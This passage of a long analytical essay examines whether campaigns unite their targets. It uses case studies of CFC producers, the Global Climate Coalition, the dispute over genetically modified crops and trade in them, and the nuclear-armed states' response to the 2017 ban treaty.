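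In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen producers from around the world also set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes. Falkner notes that they were competing fiercely for the new market while they cooperated. DuPont increased its research spending to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

Some of the CFC makers' resistance then shifted to regulation of the replacements. One group of substitutes, HCFCs, damages ozone less than CFCs do but still contains chlorine. In 1990 DuPont warned Congress against relying on other technologies, but Congress limited HCFCs anyway. Britain's ICI moved faster towards HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and tried to convince the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. By 1991 DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the end of CFCs while defending some of the HCFCs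 it hoped to sell.

### The Global Climate Coalition

American companies and trade associations founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, a year after governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess climate science. Its members included oil companies, carmakers, coal producers, electric utilities, railways and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association. The coalition lobbied against binding limits on greenhouse gases and emphasised scientific uncertainty. In 1995, however, its technical advisers wrote in an internal draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established.

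The coalition formed amid scientific warnings, wide press coverage and the first serious talk of an international treaty, so its founding is poor evidence about the effect of campaigners alone. Its break-up is better evidence, because the companies that left publicly explained why.

BP was among the first major members to leave the coalition, and was out by 1997. In a speech at Stanford University that May, its chief executive, John Browne, said that companies should consider climate policy once they could no longer dismiss the possibility of a link between greenhouse gases and warming, and that BP had reached that point. DuPont left in the same period. Shell left in 1998, explaining that it favoured precautionary action, whereas the coalition was campaigning against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries.

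Ford left the coalition in December 1999. It said membership had made it harder to pursue its environmental goals credibly, but it still opposed the Kyoto Protocol. DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors left in the first months of 2000. Leaving was a way for some of these companies to improve their reputations without changing their view of the treaty.

In 2000 the coalition changed its rules so that only trade associations could be members. A company could still support the coalition through an association without appearing on the membership list. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and in early 2002 the coalition closed, saying it had served its purpose. Its end therefore had at least two causes. Defections had made it less useful to well-known companies, and its victory on Kyoto had removed the main reason for keeping it. The second cause resembles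 Mizruchi's account of American business after the 1970s.

### Whether the opposition ended or moved

In *Networks of Opposition* (2021), the sociologist Robert Brulle mapped the membership of a dozen American coalitions that opposed climate policy between 1989 and 2015. They had about 2,000 member organisations between them. Coal companies, electric utilities and railways were central to the network, so a history focused on oil companies would miss much of the opposition. The coalitions tended to be more active when federal action on climate seemed more likely.

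This suggests that the opposition moved to other organisations after the Global Climate Coalition closed. It also fits the idea that the threat of regulation unites companies, since they organised again when new laws became plausible. But a membership list does not show how much each organisation paid or how strongly it agreed with the others. The network also does not show the effect of campaigners separately from that of the bills they supported.

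In 2009, when Congress was considering a bill to cap emissions, BP and Shell belonged to groups on both sides. They were members of the United States Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of companies and environmental groups that supported such a cap, and of the API, which organised public rallies against the bill. Counting the companies that left one coalition can therefore exaggerate how divided an industry has become.

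### Why some companies break ranks

The political scientist Amanda Kennard offers one explanation in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). A company may support a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more, because it can then win some of their customers. DuPont fits this explanation well because small CFC producers could not afford to develop substitutes, so a phase-out would remove them from the market. An oil company that sells natural gas may also benefit from a carbon tax, because burning gas to produce electricity emits much less carbon dioxide than burning coal.

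A company may also publicly disagree with its industry because its own position is more popular. In 2021, when the European Union consulted on phasing out petrol and diesel engines, Volkswagen supported the phase-out under its own name while powerful car associations opposed it. A year earlier, Volkswagen had opposed stricter pollution standards for cars but left the lobbying to its trade associations. Customers can reward a company for a popular position only if they know about it, and they find it harder to blame a company for an unpopular one when an association speaks for the whole industry.

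Scores from InfluenceMap, which tracks climate lobbying, support this account. InfluenceMap rates more than 450 large companies and their associations from 0 to 100 on how well their lobbying fits the goals of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Companies tend to score higher than their associations. The gap is more than 7 points wider for companies that sell to consumers in competitive markets than for other companies, or about 5 points wider when companies are compared within the same sector.

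Part of the difference comes from companies that took no position of their own. When associations lobbied strongly against a type of climate policy, consumer companies took no position in about 33.5% of cases, compared with 26% for other companies. When associations lobbied strongly in favour, the figures were about 4% for consumer companies and 10.5% for others.

These figures do not prove that customers caused the difference. The scores cover only lobbying that outsiders can observe, and group different laws on the same subject. A company's score on carbon taxes and its association's, for example, may come from debates over different proposals.

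A survey experiment with 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy tested how customers might react to lobbying by airlines. Participants chose between flights from two unnamed airlines. When they learned that one airline had lobbied against climate policy, the share choosing its competitor rose by 28 percentage points. The effect was the same size when they learned that the competitor had lobbied for climate policy. When they read only that an airline association had lobbied against climate policy, they did not switch between the airlines and were no more likely to take the train.

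The real effect is almost certainly smaller, because participants made imaginary choices right after reading about the lobbying, and most travellers never hear about it. The experiment still suggests why a company might prefer to leave unpopular work to an association. If so, campaigners may achieve more by publicising what individual members want than by criticising the association as a whole.

This reasoning partly explains who left the Global Climate Coalition. BP, Shell, Texaco and the carmakers all sold to the public under well-known names, while coal producers and railways mostly sold to other businesses. But Exxon also sold petrol to drivers, and it did not publicly leave. Selling to consumers seems to give a company a reason to leave, but not a sufficient one.

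### What hearings and protests changed

In *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, Hiatt, Grandy and Lee (2015) compared two ways of putting pressure on oil companies. They studied 748 publicly traded American oil and gas companies from 1982 to 2010. For each year, they counted how often climate activists testified at congressional hearings and how many climate protests reported in newspapers targeted oil and gas companies.

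The researchers measured changes in practice by counting projects that injected carbon dioxide into oil wells. The gas pushes out oil that is otherwise hard to extract, then stays underground. Only 43 of the companies ever used the method. A large increase in activist testimony (one standard deviation) made a company 75% more likely to choose it over other extraction methods the following year. Protests did not encourage companies to adopt it.

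Protests had more effect on what companies said. A similarly large increase in protests made a company 5% more likely to issue a press release defending its climate record and 3% more likely to join another climate association. Hiatt and colleagues consider most of these memberships symbolic, because the associations were not working on standards for their members. The memberships therefore do not count as evidence of a safety alliance.

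Each tactic also weakened companies' response to the other. When protests were more frequent, companies changed their practices less in response to hearings, and when activists testified more often, companies responded less to protests with press releases and memberships. The researchers had expected protests to strengthen the effect of hearings by making the activists who testified look moderate. They suggest that companies may have divided their attention between protecting their reputation and preparing for regulation, but they could not test this.

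None of the hearings led to a law, so it seems companies can change their behaviour because of a rule that is never passed. However, every company faced the same number of activist witnesses in a given year, so other events in those years could explain some of the change. The researchers controlled for several of these, including government incentives for oil recovery and which party held Congress. The practice is also a doubtful victory for climate activists because its purpose is to produce more oil, though companies did give up some profit by choosing it over the alternatives.

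In the supplementary results, more protests led individual companies to spend more on lobbying (data are available from 1999). Both tactics also led companies and their trade associations to testify more. This is some evidence that campaigns can push their targets into a closer defensive alliance, but much of the response came from companies acting separately.

### What the companies could sell instead

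The largest difference between the two industries is that CFC makers had a profitable substitute. This gave DuPont less reason to keep paying for a joint defence, like the firm with an alternative product in the worked example. DuPont could make the substitute with its existing skills and sell it to many of its existing customers. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than regulating CFCs because its costs would fall heavily on particular industries instead of being spread thinly among many users.

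Oil companies can invest in wind and solar power, but this requires different expertise and brings them into competition with specialist firms. It also does not give them a more expensive replacement for petrol that only a few of them can make. BP, which had promised more change than most of its competitors, announced in February 2025 that it would cut planned spending on renewable energy and invest more in oil and gas.

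In 2025 and 2026 the industry's common position was to oppose some climate rules but not all. The API has accepted since 2021 that a price on carbon could be good policy, but it has fought rules that would reduce demand for oil. In 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which is the legal basis for many federal limits on them. The API supported ending the limits on vehicle emissions. In January 2026, however, its president said it did not support withdrawing the finding for stationary sources such as power plants and oil facilities. Oil companies have a legal reason for this caution, since their defence against climate lawsuits relies partly on the argument that federal law already governs emissions.

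## Seed companies, food sellers and exporting states in the dispute over genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, for instance to make maize produce a toxin that kills insects. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner, 2000) reports that the area under modified crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares that year to 39.9 million in 1999. Over the same period, a campaign against the crops spread across Europe.

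Campaigners against genetically modified crops had much weaker evidence of harm than the opponents of cigarettes or CFCs. Petersen (1999) wrote in the New York Times in August that food companies in a growing number of countries were refusing the crops, although there was no clear evidence that the crops were unsafe. The dispute is therefore a fairly good test of what public alarm can achieve with little scientific evidence to support it.

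### How food sellers gave way

According to India Environment Portal's *The players and their game*, an early American shipment of modified soybeans caused an outcry in Europe because governments had let it in without public debate. Many Europeans already distrusted official assurances about food after mad cow disease and other scares. Activists destroyed test plots and warned of "Frankenstein foods".

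In 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland announced that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand products. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed in March 1999, and Unilever, Nestlé and Cadbury made similar announcements for their British products in late April. Sainsbury's also joined supermarkets from several other European countries in a consortium to find unmodified supplies. This brought the supermarkets closer together, but they were cooperating to meet the campaigners' demands.

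Shops faced other pressures besides campaigning. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, though the Royal Society later judged his experiments flawed. From that September, European law also required labels on food containing modified soya or maize. The supermarket chain Iceland had made its announcement before these events, but the bigger chains acted after both.

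*Biotech in Trouble*, a newsletter that cites the New York Times, lists Kellogg's, Kraft, McDonald's, Nestlé USA and Quaker Oats as companies that sold genetically modified food in the United States but not overseas. The science was the same everywhere, so it cannot explain the difference. But Europe had both labels and alarmed shoppers, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

American baby food is a clearer example because US law did not require modified food to be labelled. Cummins and Lilliston report in *Global Firestorm* that Gerber and Heinz announced bans on modified ingredients in 1999. Gerber's owner, Novartis, was selling modified seed to farmers while its subsidiary was keeping modified ingredients out of baby food.

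### Why campaigners pressed the shops

The sociologist Rachel Schurman, in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), argues that the structure of the industry was a main reason the European campaign worked. Shoppers cannot directly boycott seed companies, which sell to farmers who care about yields and costs, but they can leave a supermarket for a competitor. Supermarkets also had little reason to defend modified ingredients, which made their food neither tastier nor noticeably cheaper.

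Supermarkets were also powerful customers. Once a few large chains refused modified ingredients, food manufacturers had to find other supplies or lose orders, and grain traders had to pass the demand on to farmers. Campaigners could therefore shrink the market for modified seed without persuading anyone at a seed company. Food sellers had never joined a common defence of the technology, so they were not abandoning an alliance when they each gave in separately.

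Pressure could also divide a single company. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied German drug companies during an earlier dispute over genetic engineering. They found that the movement against the technology weakened its supporters inside the companies, divided company leaders and undermined commitment to the technology. Some companies moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. This is the opposite of what the conflict-cohesion hypothesis predicts, although the effect varied with how each company made decisions.

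### The seed companies' joint answer

The seed companies did not unite at first. In 1998 Monsanto, the leading company in the field, ran an advertising campaign in Britain and France and cancelled it after a public outcry. Lambrecht (2000) reports in *Biotech rivals team up in effort to sell altered food* that other companies had declined to take part. Campaigners had made Monsanto their main villain, so its rivals may have thought the problem was Monsanto's alone.

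In November 1999, *Biotech Firms Now Aim To Alter Public Opinion* (Barboza, 1999) reported that Monsanto, DuPont, Novartis and others had formed several industry-wide alliances in recent months and set aside tens of millions of dollars. Until then, the companies had avoided answering critics in the United States for fear of drawing attention to the subject. The head of Novartis's seed business said "the protest industry has gone too far".

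One result was the Council for Biotechnology Information, which opened its campaign in April 2000. Its founding companies were Aventis CropScience, BASF, Dow Chemical, DuPont, Monsanto, Novartis and Zeneca Ag Products. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade association, also took part. At the time, DuPont was suing Monsanto over the alleged theft of genetic technology. Coser expected this kind of mixed relationship in a loose group.

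Reports of the Council's budget differ. Lambrecht wrote that the companies had committed $50 million a year and might spend $250 million over five years, but BIO (2000) announced about $50 million for a programme lasting three to five years. BioCentury's *BIO, ag companies communications initiative* gives a matching breakdown of about $30 million for advertising and up to $20 million for other work. The smaller total is probably right, but it was still very large by campaigners' standards. PR Watch's *$100,000 vs $50-million* (2000) compares it with the $100,000 that activist groups were seeking for a new network.

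The Council's first television advertisement linked modified crops to medicine, which the public liked better. It showed a patient who needed a drug, a boy who could survive a childhood disease, and a cotton crop that resisted pests. The Council also bought space in major newspapers and distributed more than 100,000 brochures. Holmes (2001), in an admiring account for the public relations trade, reports that after nine months more Americans had heard of the technology and support for it was holding steady. Support might have held steady without the campaign, since few Americans had been worried.

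This alliance is better evidence that a campaign can unite its targets than any of the earlier cases. Holmes attributes the Council's creation to the activists' move from Europe to North America. No accident had occurred, and the companies had formed their alliances before members of Congress introduced a labelling bill in November 1999. However, they may have expected the bill, and they had lost sales in Europe because of import restrictions as well as public opinion. A Cornell University study published that May had also suggested that pollen from modified maize could harm monarch caterpillars.

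The alliance did not keep its members committed to agriculture. Schurman and Munro report in *Fighting for the Future of Food* that some of the world's largest firms reduced their agricultural investments or sold their agricultural divisions. In November 2000 Aventis was trying to get rid of its agricultural division, according to a press article republished by the campaign site GMWatch (2000). Campaigners had recently found StarLink, an Aventis maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Aventis's chairman, however, gave a commercial reason, saying that the company's future lay in drugs.

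### The exporting states

Governments had meanwhile been negotiating the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on moving living modified organisms across borders. Its central procedure, advance informed agreement, requires an exporter to get the importing country's consent before a first shipment. Developing countries wanted the treaty because many had no rules of their own, and they remembered rich countries dumping hazardous waste on poor ones.

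In the summer of 1998 Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay formed the Miami Group, named after the city where they met. Pomerance (2000), who had been responsible for American policy in the talks, describes the group's position in *The Biosafety Protocol* as that of agricultural exporters. The group accepted a consent requirement for seeds and other organisms that would enter the environment, but not for grain that people or animals would eat. Exporters feared that requiring consent for grain would mean getting permission for each shipment and separating modified from unmodified grain all the way from the farm.

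Companies formed the Global Industry Coalition in the same year. It claimed to represent more than 2,200 firms in 130 countries, but Bled (2008), in *Getting the strongest players doesn't make a winning team*, found that a few North American representatives steered it. American companies also pushed to close a European industry group that had preferred dialogue to lobbying. The new coalition persuaded few governments outside the Miami Group. European delegates walked out of one meeting because they disliked the coalition's lobbying style, and by the end developing countries refused to meet it.

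The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. The European Union and the developing countries had offered a text that included many of the Miami Group's demands, but the group rejected it. The United States thought no agreement was better than a bad one. Governments met again in Montreal and adopted the protocol on 29 January 2000. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) sets out the final terms, which gave the Miami Group some of what it wanted.

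| What the Miami Group wanted | What the protocol contains |
|---|---|
| No advance consent for grain meant for food, feed or processing | No advance consent, but countries may still refuse imports |
| Import decisions based on science, without a general precautionary rule | Decisions need a risk assessment, but countries may refuse imports when the evidence is incomplete |
| No change to obligations under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | A preamble under which existing obligations do not change, but the protocol is not subordinate to them |
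| No detailed identification of modified grain in mixed shipments | A label that the shipment "may contain" modified organisms, with a decision on details postponed |

Participants and scholars disagree about who won. Pomerance thought the group had achieved a significant number of its objectives, but Bled concludes that it lost every major point except the exemption of grain from advance consent. That exemption was very important because grain and similar commodities made up the vast majority of trade in modified organisms. However, the precautionary wording gave Europe's policy more international legitimacy, so Bled is right that the group's unity did not bring it victory.

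### Whether alarm or import rules united the exporters

The Miami Group's demands were almost entirely about trade, which suggests that import rules united its members. The timing also suggests this. In 1996 Canada turned down an American invitation to work out a common position, but it accepted in 1998, after negotiators had begun to narrow the draft treaty to fewer options. European alarm also grew in those two years, so the timing alone doesn't show that import rules united the group.

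New Zealand, Brazil and Thailand declined invitations to the group's meetings. Alarm in Europe was more an opportunity than a threat for a country like Brazil. It exported large quantities of soybeans but did not yet allow farmers to plant modified ones, so it could sell to European buyers who were avoiding the American crop.

Brazil temporarily legalised modified soybeans in 2003. Philippine Star's *Long road ahead for Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2004) lists Brazil and New Zealand as members of a larger "Miami + Group" formed that year. Brazil's change supports the explanation that states joined because of their trade interests, but New Zealand's membership supports it less clearly because New Zealand grew no modified crops commercially.

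Governments' positions could also differ from those of their companies. Bled describes research by Evelyne Dufault, who found that Canada's seed traders could not separate modified from unmodified grain but offered to accept a threshold and a label. Officials rejected the offer because the government would have been legally responsible for any damage. They told other delegations only that separation was not feasible.

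The campaign made import rules more threatening to the exporters, but campaigners did not create those rules. Malaysia had proposed international measures on biosafety in 1991, and the negotiations attracted little publicity until 1999. Germany, for example, had favoured a weak protocol under pressure from its industry and scientists, but later joined a common European position in favour of binding rules as public concern grew.

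Protest may also have made the exporters more willing to compromise. Campaigners from the Miami Group's own countries accused their governments of obstruction, and Third World Network describes protesters in Montreal chanting "Shame on the Miami Group". Peter Andrée, whom Bled cites, thinks the group gave way on several key points because it did not want to appear to reject a global consensus. Public attention seems to have weakened its resistance at the end, although the other governments were also united against it.

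### The complaint to the World Trade Organization

The exporters had more direct reason to object to Europe's import restrictions. As public concern grew, several European governments banned modified crops, and in the late 1990s the EU stopped approving new ones. American maize growers had been unable to export to Europe since autumn 1998. In 1999 the United States and Canada proposed moving discussion of trade in modified crops to the WTO, where free trade had more weight, but European environment ministers and developing countries objected.

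In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the halt in approvals. The three had grown about 99% of the world's modified crops in 1999. Australia, Chile and Uruguay joined only as third parties, which can submit arguments but do not bring the case. The governments with the most modified crops to sell therefore did most of the work.

In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a general moratorium on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, which had caused undue delay. It also ruled against bans in six member states because they were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether Europe's approval law was legal, and it did not apply the Cartagena Protocol, which the complainants had not joined.

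The ruling changed little for shoppers. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004 under stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and European supermarkets still had no reason to stock food their customers disliked. Canada settled its case in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, while the United States did not.

Campaigners helped bring about the European moratorium, which governments would probably not have imposed without public opposition. Exporters lost sales as a result, which led to the complaint. But they united to regain a market, and there is little sign that hostility to the campaigners was enough to hold them together.

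### Modified wheat

Wheat is a test of this explanation. Around 2000, Monsanto was developing a wheat that could survive its weedkiller Roundup. Many farmers in North America opposed it, although farmers there had supported modified maize and soybeans. If they had been defending the technology against its critics, they should have supported the wheat too.

America exported about half of its wheat, and Canada exported most of its crop. People ate much of this wheat directly, whereas animals ate most of the maize and soya. Buyers in Japan and Europe warned that they would not accept genetically modified wheat. They might also have refused ordinary wheat from any country that grew the modified kind, for fear that the two would mix. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold western Canada's wheat abroad, asked Monsanto to withdraw its application for approval of modified wheat. Monsanto shelved the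 product in May 2004.

Public alarm still mattered, because foreign millers worried about how their own customers would react. But it divided growers from the seed company, just as it had divided supermarkets from seed companies in Europe. To protect exports, Canada's government fought for modified grain in the protocol talks, while its main wheat exporter opposed modified wheat for the same reason.

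In May 2009 growers' organisations in the United States, Canada and Australia announced they would work towards introducing modified wheat in all three countries at the same time. Wheat had been losing land to maize and soybeans, which benefited from more investment in new varieties. A country that moved alone could lose its customers to the other two, but a joint move would leave buyers with fewer other suppliers. This is the coordination problem in the stag hunt, and the joint statement did not solve it. A decade later, no company had brought modified wheat to market in any of the three countries.

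In 2020, Argentina became the first country to approve a genetically modified wheat for cultivation, a drought-tolerant variety. It made commercial sales conditional on approval by Brazil, the main buyer of Argentine wheat, which came in 2021. Brazil's approval did more to bring the crop to market than the agreement among competing growers.

### The rules and the industry by 2026

The Cartagena Protocol is still in force, and the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have never joined it. Exporting governments and companies have continued to cooperate in negotiations under it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2018) obtained documents that it interprets as showing lobbyists working with "like-minded" regulators on guidance about risk assessment and newer genetic techniques.

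European farmers still grow almost no modified crops except some insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal, but the EU imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, if breeders could have produced similar changes by conventional methods. Food from these plants would not need a special label. Older modified crops would remain under the existing law.

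In the United States, food manufacturers and seed companies united against labels on genetically modified food, together spending more than $40 million to defeat a California ballot measure in 2012. Their common position weakened in January 2016, when Campbell Soup endorsed compulsory national labelling. Later that year Congress passed a federal labelling law that preempted a stricter one in Vermont, and companies have had to comply since 2022. Some of these manufacturers had removed modified ingredients from their products in Europe, so the same company could act against the seed makers' interests there while defending them in the United States.

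The Council for Biotechnology Information lasted much longer than the three to five years its founders had planned. U.S. Right to Know, a group critical of the industry, calculates from tax records that the Council spent over $28 million between 2014 and 2019. About half went to the public relations firm Ketchum to run GMO Answers, a website that promoted genetically modified crops. The Council closed in 2019 and transferred the website to CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association. By then, after mergers and sales, four companies owned the agricultural businesses of the Council's seven founding companies: Bayer, BASF, Corteva and Syngenta.

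## Nuclear-armed states and the campaign for a ban treaty

The exporters in the Miami Group sold similar crops and had no quarrel with one another. Nuclear-armed states are often military rivals, so an alliance among them would be much more surprising.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five of the nine nuclear-armed states as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups founded in 2007, wants all nine states to give up their nuclear weapons.

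### From Oslo to the treaty

Disarmament talks had long focused on warhead numbers and the balance between rivals. Around 2010, ICAN, the Red Cross and several governments began to emphasise what the weapons would do to people. In March 2013, Norway held a conference in Oslo on whether anyone could help the survivors of a nuclear explosion. Delegates from 127 states heard that no government or relief agency could cope. Mexico hosted a second conference in February 2014, and Austria hosted a third in Vienna that December. Austria then pledged to work to close a legal gap, since treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones.

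On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* (2017), the treaty's main purpose was to stigmatise nuclear weapons and so push the states that have them towards disarmament. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another state to deploy them on their territory. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. It binds only the states that join.

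*Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* traces the dispute to two ideas of security. Supporters of the treaty want to ban the weapons immediately. The nuclear-armed states and their allies rely on deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.

The effect of this campaign is easier to separate from other causes than that of most earlier campaigns, because no nuclear accident set it off and the effects of the bomb had been known since 1945. But governments did much of the campaigning, and the treaty was their goal, so opposition to the treaty was also opposition to the campaign.

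### What the five powers did together

All five recognised nuclear powers stayed away from the Oslo conference, though India and Pakistan attended. The five had consulted one another, and all said the conference would distract from practical work in existing forums. Nobody had drafted a ban treaty yet, so they were reacting to the campaign rather than to a proposed law, although they may have guessed that the campaign was moving towards one.

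The campaign did not create the five powers' habit of consulting each other. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) records that Britain's defence secretary proposed a conference of the five in February 2008, and that they held the first one in London in September 2009. They were still meeting in February 2024, when Russia chaired a conference in Riyadh.

China, France, Russia, the UK and the US made their clearest joint attack on the treaty at the United Nations in October 2018. "We will not support, sign or ratify this Treaty," they declared, as quoted in TASS's *Russia, UK, China, US, France won’t sign Treaty*. They also denied that it contributed to customary international law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as law. Customary law can bind a state that hasn't signed a treaty, unless that state has consistently objected, so the joint statement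 had some legal value as an objection.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear-weapon states shared interests before anyone campaigned for a ban. Their statement, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2018), begins by praising the NPT, then fifty years old. The ban treaty denies the status of nuclear-weapon state to everyone.

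In October 2020 the American government wrote to states that had ratified the ban treaty and urged them to withdraw. American officials claimed in the letter that the five powers and the NATO allies "stand unified in our opposition to the potential repercussions" of the treaty (Lederer 2020, reporting for the Associated Press). This is weaker evidence of unity than the joint statement, because one government was speaking for the others. The letter also had little effect. Two days after the report, Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify, which was enough to bring the treaty into force.

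### Where the five powers parted

The United States and Britain attended the Vienna conference in December 2014, while Russia and France stayed away and China sent only an unofficial participant. The United States said it had not come to negotiate a ban. It had abandoned the shared tactic of staying away but still held the five states' common position on disarmament.

The five also split in October 2016, when a UN committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to start negotiations on a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, but China abstained, as did India and Pakistan. North Korea voted in favour, though it later boycotted the talks.

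When the negotiations opened in March 2017, the American ambassador led a public protest outside the hall, with the British and French ambassadors beside her. On the day the treaty was adopted, the same three governments declared that they did not intend ever to join it. Russia and China did not sign that statement, although neither intended to join the treaty. All five governments first signed a common text fifteen months later.

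The three Western powers probably took the lead because the campaign threatened them more than it threatened Russia and China. The treaty forbids its members to host another country's nuclear weapons, and the United States keeps some of its own in Europe. If campaigners persuaded the Dutch or German public, they would create a problem for NATO but not for Russia. Campaigners also find it easier to pressure governments that face free elections and a free press. Russia and China might even have gained from the campaign, much as a company can gain when campaigners single out a competitor.

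Refusing to sign also had few drawbacks for the five states. Each would have refused whatever the others did, so they did not face the free-riding problem that makes alliances between companies difficult. Issuing a joint statement of what all five had already decided is real cooperation, but it is weak evidence that they trusted one another.

### The allies

NATO was already a military alliance with a common nuclear policy, so its opposition to the treaty does not by itself show that the campaign made the alliance more united. Before the 2016 vote, the United States sent its allies a paper urging them to vote against negotiations, and nearly all of them did. Gibbons's *Superpower Norm Suppression* places this opposition in a longer history of American attempts to stop new international norms from becoming treaties.

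The Netherlands abstained in 2016, attended the negotiations under pressure from its parliament, and then cast the only vote against the finished treaty. The NATO allies issued joint statements rejecting the treaty in September 2017 and December 2020. In the second, they also denied, as the five powers had, that it contributed to customary law.

Four allies, Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, still attended the first meeting of the treaty's members in June 2022 as observers, who could speak but not vote. The Netherlands did not return in 2023, and the other three stayed away in March 2025. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) notes that Italy had never attended, even as an observer.

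At the March 2025 meeting, the treaty's members declared that nuclear deterrence threatens everyone's survival. European members of NATO were then discussing whether to accept France's offer to protect them with its nuclear weapons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had made deterrence more attractive to them, but four allies attended a treaty meeting for the first time after the invasion, so it cannot be the only reason the allies later united. Changes of government and growing doubt about American protection may also have mattered. The allies still seem to have united mainly because of a military threat, not because campaigners had become more threatening.

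### Whether the unity reached arms control

A safety alliance among nuclear powers would need to bind them to limits that others could check. The United States and Russia accepted such limits in the New START treaty, which they signed in 2010. According to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Each side inspected the other's bases, and they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons. The treaty was signed three years before the Oslo conference, so the humanitarian campaign could not have caused it.

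The New START treaty between Russia and the United States weakened as the campaign for a ban grew. Russia halted inspections and data exchanges in 2023, though both sides said they still respected the treaty's limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that President Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but President Trump gave no formal answer. Trump wanted a better agreement that would include China. China refused to negotiate because it had about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States had around 4,000 each. Russia argued that any wider agreement should cover Britain and France.

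In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of an informal understanding that the two sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Six months later there was still no agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under current conditions.

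The NPT has not kept the five together either. At their review conference in May 2026, its members failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Negotiators had already weakened the draft a great deal. They had removed a direct call on the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

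The five have sometimes agreed on more than their opposition to the ban. In January 2022 their leaders jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and that they must never fight one. UN News (2022) described the declaration as the five leaders' first statement about avoiding an arms race. They issued it just before an NPT review conference was due to open, which gave them a reason to show progress on disarmament. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began threatening the West with its nuclear weapons.

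Trump, Putin and President Xi of China repeated the declaration about nuclear war at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, which Britain and France did not attend. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date or format for it, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they did not commit to reducing their arsenals, and that Putin conceded nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

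The five states are therefore united mostly in rejecting the ban treaty, defending the NPT and repeating a general principle about nuclear war. Their unity did not produce limits on their weapons or preserve the limits that two of them already had. The campaign probably did not cause that failure, since the war in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal and Trump's dislike of New START explain it much more directly.

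### Why criticism can make a state defiant

The ban treaty is an attempt to shame states into changing. Researchers have studied shaming mostly in human rights, where they find it can backfire.

In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the effect of shaming depends on the relationship between the critic and the target. A government has reason to take criticism from an ally seriously because it values the alliance. It can dismiss the same criticism from a rival as an attack, and may gain support at home by resisting. But governments are reluctant to criticise their allies, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work, as Terman explains in Public Seminar.

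Terman's evidence includes cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies. With Erik Voeten, she also studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments take turns commenting on each other's human rights records at the United Nations. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) reports that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but also more likely to accept recommendations from them. However, a state may accept a partner's recommendation out of politeness and then ignore it.

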